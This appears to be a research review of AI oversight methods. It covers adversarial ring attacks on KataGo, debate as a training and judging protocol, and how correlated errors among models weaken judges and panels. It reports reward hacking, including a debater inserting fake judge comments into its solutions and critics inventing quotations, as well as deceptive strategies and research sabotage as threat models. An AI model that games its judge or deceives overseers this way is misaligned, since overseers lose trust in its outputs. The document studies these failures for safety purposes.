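The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't make the recapture it needs, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

All the other attacks in the table use rings, which differ in size, shape or the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person. The nine-round program could beat all eight attackers from its training, but it had not learned a general rule that protected it from the next one.

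The defences did increase the computation needed for a successful attack. Against the 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, an attacker won 65% of games after training for the equivalent of 750 days on one V100 graphics chip. The separately trained attacker had the equivalent of 1,401 days against the nine-round program and won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker did much better, but it had trained against every intermediate version of the program, which an outsider normally could not do.

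Defending against a known attack takes little computation. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if researchers could find new attacks with less computation.

### Network design or training

Most strong Go programs have used *convolutional* networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Information needs many layers to cross the board, so such a network might evaluate each part of a ring separately and fail to detect that the parts are connected. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolution might explain the weakness, and the transformer program tested this idea.

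The transformer program reached about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals, but it still lost games to the ring attack. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and *Vision transformer* describes a game that Pelrine won by hand. A program can therefore have this weakness without using convolution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way may give a program little reason to explore.

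An experiment by Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates both explanations. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. They then had each play the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games, while the one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 24%.

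The network's design therefore seems to matter, at least against an adversary that hasn't trained against it. Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary, and retraining defeated the earlier defences. The 70% figure also suggests that a program can have this weakness without ever playing itself. Human players rarely build large rings either, so the common cause may be that the training games contain too few of them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these networks were smaller than KataGo's and may have lost some games through general weakness.

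KataGo's training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that KataGo has since released transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often. None of these announcements mentions a test against ring attacks. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that, thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu still regards the underlying problem as unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for anyone to supply an example of each.

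## Debate: two models argue and a judge picks the winner

A beginner at Go can't tell whether a superhuman program's move was good, but can count the final score to see which of two programs won. *Debate* is meant to make a similar comparison possible for questions that have no scoring rules. Two models argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge.

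### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests this method for tasks that people can't judge directly. Each debater sees the question and states an answer of its own choice. Both may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The debaters then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't have to hear everything about both places.

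The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a counting problem. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it, so if Alice's two counts add up to 170, at least one of them is false. Her opponent, Bob, points to a false one, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and whether that one number is prime. For numbers up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 rounds.

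A judge who can only check proposed solutions directly can handle the problems in a class computer scientists call NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To point to the false half, for example, Bob must be able to count the primes in it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that require much less computing power from the honest side. The number of steps the honest side needs grows only polynomially with problem size, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

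Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, and with randomly chosen pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

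Most of the lies that succeeded were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules allowed the programs to reveal only the white pixels of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't show the black gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

Neither program could misreport a pixel, and the judge had learned from correctly labelled digits. People are less reliable judges. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might believe whatever they already wanted to, or fail to follow a debate about, say, a proof thousands of pages long.

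### Rival answers and criticised answers

Researchers use "debate" for two designs. In the holiday example, two answers compete and the judge picks the better one. This signal is relative, so if neither debater knows a good destination, the less bad suggestion wins. In the prime example, Alice gives the only answer, Bob attacks it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. Alice and Bob still compete, but the judge applies an absolute standard.

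Rival answers can also lead to a good result. If Alice names a poor destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so with perfect play only the best destination cannot be beaten. This works if the opponent can find the better answer and the judge can recognise it. But two copies of one model will often make the same mistake, and then neither will offer a better answer.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, judge a debate design by an absolute measure, the distance between the winning answer and the truth. In their simplest model, each debater reveals one true fact per round, and the judge draws the correct conclusion from the revealed facts. They prove that N rounds are enough for the true answer to win if it depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal all of them alone.

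If a debate has too few rounds, a debater can win by wasting time. Suppose the question is whether a string of four random digits, each 0 or 1, contains an even number of ones. The honest debater can reveal one digit per round, but there are only three rounds. The opponent uses its turns to reveal irrelevant facts. Every statement in the debate is true, but the answer depends on the missing digit, so the judge still puts the chance of an even number at 50%.

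### Win rates in self-play

As in other self-play, a debater's win rate against a copy of itself can't show how good it is. With rival answers, it averages 50%. If Alice always proposes and Bob always criticises, the win rate can differ from 50%, but it mixes up three quantities. Let p be the share of Alice's answers that are correct, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

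Alice's win rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Very different situations can produce the same number:

| | Alice's answers that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Better answers, harsher critic | 75% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Worse answers, more gullible judge | 25% | 90% | 50% | 60% |

To distinguish these cases, a developer needs some questions with known answers.

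### Google DeepMind's training experiment

The best evidence on whether debate training works comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed frozen throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

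One model played both roles, writing a solution as Alice and a critique of it as Bob. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the model with the same judge and no critic, and also with rewards for answers that matched the key. At its best, each version solved this share of problems that it hadn't trained on:

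| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Checked answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, since (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45. This figure is rough because the gain is only about two percentage points and the answer-key result comes from a single run.

After the peak, with the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

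To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If w is Alice's win rate, their formula is equivalent to

reliability = (s − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (w(1 − w)))

In the table of invented cases, reliability is 0.61 at the start of training and 0.35 in the other two cases. In the real experiment, reliability fell steadily when the judge worked alone but stayed stable for much longer with debate. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate, which helps a developer who has no answer key and can't tell when to stop training.

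Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. The three runs with the judge alone differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how much the slower training alone would have delayed the reward hacking. The higher peak and the debaters' different behaviour suggest that the critic also contributed.

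Bob's usual instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because conceding earned little reward. It learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge, and to complain about ambiguous wording, which occasionally won a few votes. Training for reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training brought its accuracy up to about the usual peak.

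Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding only the one it preferred. In this preliminary test, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge graded one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The researchers had expected seeing a correct solution to make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one. Comparing two solutions therefore did not reproduce the improvement from debate, which came from having a critic.

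### When the critic wins too often

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long criticism. As in the number games, a side that almost always loses has little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that models trained by debate will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The drawback of the limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

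A weaker judge was easier to fool. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted and limiting its response to under 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply raised accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge, but her replies were also full of capital letters, bold type and accusations.

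In 2026, Wells and colleagues reported a more worrying result from a similar experiment, with Qwen3-30B as the debater and a weaker judge. Alice's answers improved during training, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution, whether or not it contained a mistake.

Answers can improve even under such a judge. Suppose it accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours correct answers. But a company that used the same judge to decide which answers to release would discard 80% of the correct ones.

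Kenton and colleagues think the results differ mainly because their own task was harder. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of their problems and a judge that was already good at marking them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind experiment, the model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising, and the researchers trained all of its parameters. Their explanation is plausible but untested. Their own early runs, in which Bob won nearly everything, suggest that the word limit may explain as much of the difference as the harder problems do.

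### What the earlier experiments measured

Earlier studies mostly tested whether debates help a judge, not whether they produce a better model. A common test uses a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and a question with two possible answers. The debaters have read the story and can quote from it, but the judge hasn't read it. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

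The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reviews three results from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that as AI debaters became better at winning, judges became more accurate. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues to the judge, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. However, the AI judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time, so consultancy was an easy baseline to beat. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a better-calibrated judge and a Llama model that debated itself. Judges again became more accurate as the debater improved, and this gain was significant only for debate.

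An earlier DeepMind study, also led by Zachary Kenton, tested debate on questions where no text was hidden from the judge. On these questions, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of debate's advantage in the story experiments may therefore come from the debaters' access to the text, because a judge who hasn't read the story can learn a lot from accurate quotations.

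In all the story experiments, one of the two answers was correct. According to the talk, researchers know much less about how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that training still improves the model. The 2024 studies also showed only that judges became more accurate, which doesn't mean that the models did.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) report evidence that winning debates is a guide to truth. They evolved written debating strategies by tournament and kept those with the highest Elo ratings. In one run with a small model and ten questions, the correlation between a strategy's rating and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.892. But the tournament included a group of strategies that the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which widens the range of both measures and makes a high correlation easier to get.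 In their main example, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

### What a useful objection looks like

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked more closely at what the critic contributes. They gave the judge one answer to a programming or logic problem and asked whether it was correct. In debate, a separate critic could agree or disagree with the answer. In their version of consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the answer. They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and on wrong answers.

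Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a debater with a weaker judge, and by almost nothing in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections instead of just repeating them. The improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

One problem was to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program checked only that s was at least n. Without the critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2n − 1, the judge worked this out for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

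A correct objection can also fail to persuade the judge. In another case, the critic noticed that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, but the judge wrongly claimed that the code handled this case separately and accepted the answer. In that pairing, judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% of the time in debate. Having a critic seems to have made them less likely to check for themselves.

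Speeches after the first critique changed hardly any verdicts, so for marking answers, one independent objection worked as well as a full debate. DeepMind's test with the weakened judge suggests that longer debates may affect training differently.

Mathematics adds a difficulty because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. If the judge only has to decide whether the final answer is correct, a critic who points out a real flaw in the reasoning may lead it to the wrong verdict. Elasky and colleagues found many such solutions, even to recent olympiad problems, and suggest marking each step against written criteria.

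### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, with one defending a true statement and the other its opposite. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

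Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A single adviser didn't help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results are good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, though 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. When several people judged and their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate improved people's answers to a different question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but their statistical test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the result provides no real evidence of transfer.

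AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers didn't give them a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The evidence for both changes is weak (p = 0.044 and p = 0.068). These judges also started with far more correct answers than the people did, so there was less for a debate to correct. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate than the human judges. These results are a reason to test each AI judge before relying on debate, but they don't show that people are better judges.

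### Resolving a disagreement together

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, ICML, 2026) has the two models cooperate instead of compete. When they disagree, they look for the *crux*, the specific premise or step they disagree on. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

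They tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. The judges were much weaker models. Averaged over all conditions, accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Joint resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models alone | 64.6% |

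One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Debate did no better in this test, which forced each model to defend its first answer to the end, even if the other model had convinced it. This departs from Irving and colleagues' principle that nobody should have to lie.

Joint resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but a user who knew which model was generally better could have done slightly better by always accepting that model's answer. The two models agreed in at least 96% of discussions, and GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy of joint resolution therefore depended almost entirely on how often the models agreed on the correct answer. When they agreed on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge almost never caught the error. With stronger judges,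 debate beat joint resolution by about three points.

Jiang and colleagues did not train any models with joint resolution. Training might make agreement traps more common, because two models rewarded for agreeing could learn to agree too easily. In a similar case, a model rewarded for matching its own majority answer learned to give the same answer every time.

### What must hold for winning to imply truth

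A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to show that a model trained to win also gives correct answers. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would need. They wrote it for an AI research agent inside an AI company, where the danger is that the agent sabotages the research. Their main conditions are:

- Training has brought both debaters close to the best play possible. A model could prevent this by never trying certain winning arguments, so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out.
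- The honest debater can defeat a false argument with a realistic amount of computing. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither side can find in practice. Under the older rules, a dishonest debater could win with one.
- The judge is usually right about the simple claims at which a debate ends. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't.
- Small errors in the probabilities along the way don't change the conclusion. The protocol that they favour depends on this, because one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true.
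- The model stays honest in use, which they hope to ensure by continuing to train it through debate.
- The remaining wrong answers can't cause a disaster.

The DeepMind experiment gives partial evidence on the first condition. Kenton and colleagues had Alice and Bob play opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, a form of cross-play, and found that both had mostly stopped improving after about 40% of the run, with no clear cycles. But accuracy levelled off below what the same model reached with checked answers, so Alice and Bob had not found the best play available. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, but it learned slowly. Bob could learn to recognise correct solutions when that was its only task, so the difficulty seems to lie in convincing the judge.

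In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines. Even a complete case would only limit the share of wrong answers, and someone would still have to decide what share is acceptable. They therefore chose a setting in which a few mistakes should do little harm. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back written results after a fixed period, and starts afresh each time.

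## When competitors and judges make the same mistakes

Debate works only if one model can detect the other's errors, and leaderboards and self-play similarly rely on competitors to expose errors. Suppose two models each answer 20% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and exactly one is right on 32%. On 100 questions, a good judge comparing their answers can then catch 16 of each model's 20 errors. But if both models are wrong on the same 20%, they tie on every question, just as two perfect models would.

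### How often models fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
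|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more on HELM. In the researchers' regression, two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong. That figure rises to 74% for two models one standard deviation above average, while sharing a company adds only 2 points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

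Random wrong answers are a low baseline, because some wrong options tempt almost everyone. A fairer measure also has to allow for accuracy, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. *Error consistency* does this by counting the questions that both models get right or both get wrong:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors would be both right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. The measure is 0 in that case, 1 if the models err on exactly the same questions, and 0.375 if they are both wrong on 10% of questions.

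*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined error consistency into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. If our two models always failed on the same four-option questions but chose different wrong options with full confidence, error consistency would be 1 and CAPA only 0.42. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

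Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.20.

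A higher correlation doesn't mean that models fail together more often. If two judges each have an error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

This comes to about 5% for two of the frontier judges and 16% for two of the small ones. The frontier judges share fewer failures, but when one is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the small models. A second frontier judge therefore catches a smaller share of the first one's errors than a second small judge would.

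As models improve, mistakes in the answer key account for more of their apparent errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the five most accurate models on a difficult image test made 42% to 48% of their errors on images whose labels looked wrong. AI judges flagged some of those labels, so a few of the flags may be mistakes that the judges share with the models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. A high correlation doesn't have to come from a shared misconception, because two forecasters who both sensibly give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors whichever way it lands.

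### When the judge shares the mistake

Now suppose model A is wrong on 10 of 100 questions and model B on 20 others. The judge catches all of A's errors but shares a fraction h of B's, and on those questions it prefers B's wrong answer to A's right one. Then

A's wins = 20 × (1 − h)

B's wins = 10 + 20 × h

B comes out ahead as soon as the judge shares more than a quarter of its errors, although B is wrong twice as often.

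Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral one.

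Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated models weaker than the judge, especially those related to it, and underrated stronger models, whose correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake.

A judge's favouritism towards its own model family can distort scores without changing the ranking much, as in Remeli and Hardt's study. But correcting for this favouritism does not remove errors that different families share.

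### Time is a river

Open-ended prompts have no wrong answers to count, so researchers measure how alike the answers are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models write 50 answers to each of 100 such prompts. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with a score of 1 for identical lists. Answers from different models to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

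*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that most of this gap could come simply from answering the same prompt. One metaphor may compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short texts about time. Even answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

Some of the similarity was still real. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% of 2,150 metaphors for time from 43 of the original study's models used a river, as did 81% of 750 from 15 newer models. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested. But people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. However, Kim and colleagues cite research in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other more than people's did.

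When two responses both use a river metaphor, a judge can pick the better-written one, but the vote won't penalize either for using an image that nearly every other model would have used.

### Where the similarity comes from

Models could become alike because they learn from the same text, learn from one another or from the same judge, or are selected through the same contests. The evidence is strongest for learning from the same text.

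In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. They began a prompt with "Sure! Happy to help" and asked for metaphors. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, so these preferences existed before any training on comparisons. In two model families that the researchers followed through later training, answers were already very similar after the models had learned to imitate example answers. DPO and reinforcement learning increased the similarity only slightly.

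Fortier and colleagues conclude that imitation training can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the model learned an odd food metaphor from just five to seven copies of it. They also didn't examine the original training text. As *The One-Word Census* (2026) notes, models increasingly write the web pages that later models learn from, so the effects of shared text and copying are hard to separate.

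Copying can make models alike. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), researchers trained a model on Claude's outputs. Its similarity to Claude in tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training, fell by 0.05. The experiment doesn't show how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from copying.

The evidence on preference training is limited. Hossain and colleagues trained three open models with GRPO to judge answers, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But they trained the models for only 100 steps on about 200 pairs, far less than a commercial developer would use.

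The closest study on competition is *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* by Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), which used Arena ratings of 422 models in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-placed model shrank by 53%. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were behind. Each extra 10 points of deficit was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release.

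The researchers also checked whether the models were becoming the same kind of model. They subtracted each developer's overall strength and each category's average level, which left a profile of each developer's relative strengths. Across all developers, these profiles were about as similar as would be expected by chance. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter, but the profiles became less pronounced in the later period. Raman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the leaderboard caused any of this. Two models with equal ratings in mathematics may also fail on quite different problems.

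Theory and simulations suggest that the effect of competition depends on what it rewards. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if it is correct and nobody else gives it. This rule favours variety, and Raghavan argues that markets do too. Arena has no such rule, so a model is not penalised for giving a good answer that many other models would also give.

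*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) compares two ways of selecting models. The population quickly lost variety when an algorithm simply kept and recombined the best models, but it retained models with complementary strengths when those that solved the same training example had to share a limited reward for it.

So selection can make a population more alike when winners are copied. None of these studies shows that competition between developers has made their language models' errors more similar. Kim's and Goel's measurements show only that the similarity exists. Developers can't normally copy a rival's model, but they can train on its answers. If they use contest results to choose which model's answers to train on, the contest could indirectly increase similarity.

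### Do mixed panels help?

The most common remedy is to have several different models judge and take a majority vote. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, statisticians estimate how many independent votes they are worth with

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between the judges' errors (ρ) was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never have agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

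On the first set of questions, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. But Kohli could identify the best judge only because the answers were known. The average judge scored 67.5% on the first set, so a panel is still a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which judge to trust.

Hossain and colleagues mixed strong and weak judges, whose errors correlated at only 0.07. RewardBench, described above, is a test with known right choices, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains people's judgments about safety.

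| Panel | Effective votes on RewardBench | Majority right on RewardBench | Majority right on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Independence among judges helps only if the judges are also good. On RewardBench, the mixed panel had the highest number of effective votes, but three strong judges with similar errors were more accurate. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixed panel did best, but its lead over the small models was seven pairs out of 300, which could be chance.

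### Different competitors and known answers

The same trade-off applies to choosing a competitor because it is different. By a rough calculation from Hossain and colleagues' averages, a frontier model is wrong on 11 of 100 pairs. A second frontier model would be right on about 5 or 6 of those, and a small open model on about 6. But the small model would also be wrong on 29 pairs that the first model got right, compared with 5 or 6 for the second frontier model. Using the small model would therefore mean checking many more disagreements to find about the same number of errors. A more useful kind of different competitor is an opponent trained to find faults, like the one that exposed KataGo's blind spot.

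Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models gained more when their mistakes differed from those of the weaker models. The correlation between how similar the two models were and how much the strong one gained was −0.85, and −0.35 after controlling for their difference in accuracy.

Trusting the majority answer of many models is less promising. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but on a test with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure by itself therefore doesn't support the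 paper's inference that the group collectively "knows" the answers.

Of these remedies, only questions with known answers can reveal a fault that every competitor and judge shares. A small set is enough to find common faults. If all the models fail on 5% of questions, a random sample of 100 will contain about five of them. If they fail on one question in 1,000, a sample of 100 will miss the problem 90% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

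The answer key also has to be right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes that newer tests copied unchanged from the answer keys of older ones. Agreement among models can help find such mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), all usable model answers agreed with each other and contradicted the key on 134 of 1,500 questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, so the researchers call these questions only candidates for correction, and a person still has to check the images.

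## Safety approval by comparison with what already exists

Nobody can look up whether a new hip implant, drug or AI model is safe enough to release, so regulators and developers often ask the easier question of whether it is about as safe as something people already use.

An "about as safe" standard needs a margin, because no test can prove that two products are exactly equal. Suppose each new product may be 2% less safe than the one it is compared with, and every developer uses the whole allowance. If the comparison is always with the latest product, the nth new product is 0.98ⁿ times as safe as the original. The tenth is about 18% less safe than the original, although every product passed. If all ten had to be compared with the original, none that passed could be more than 2% less safe than it.

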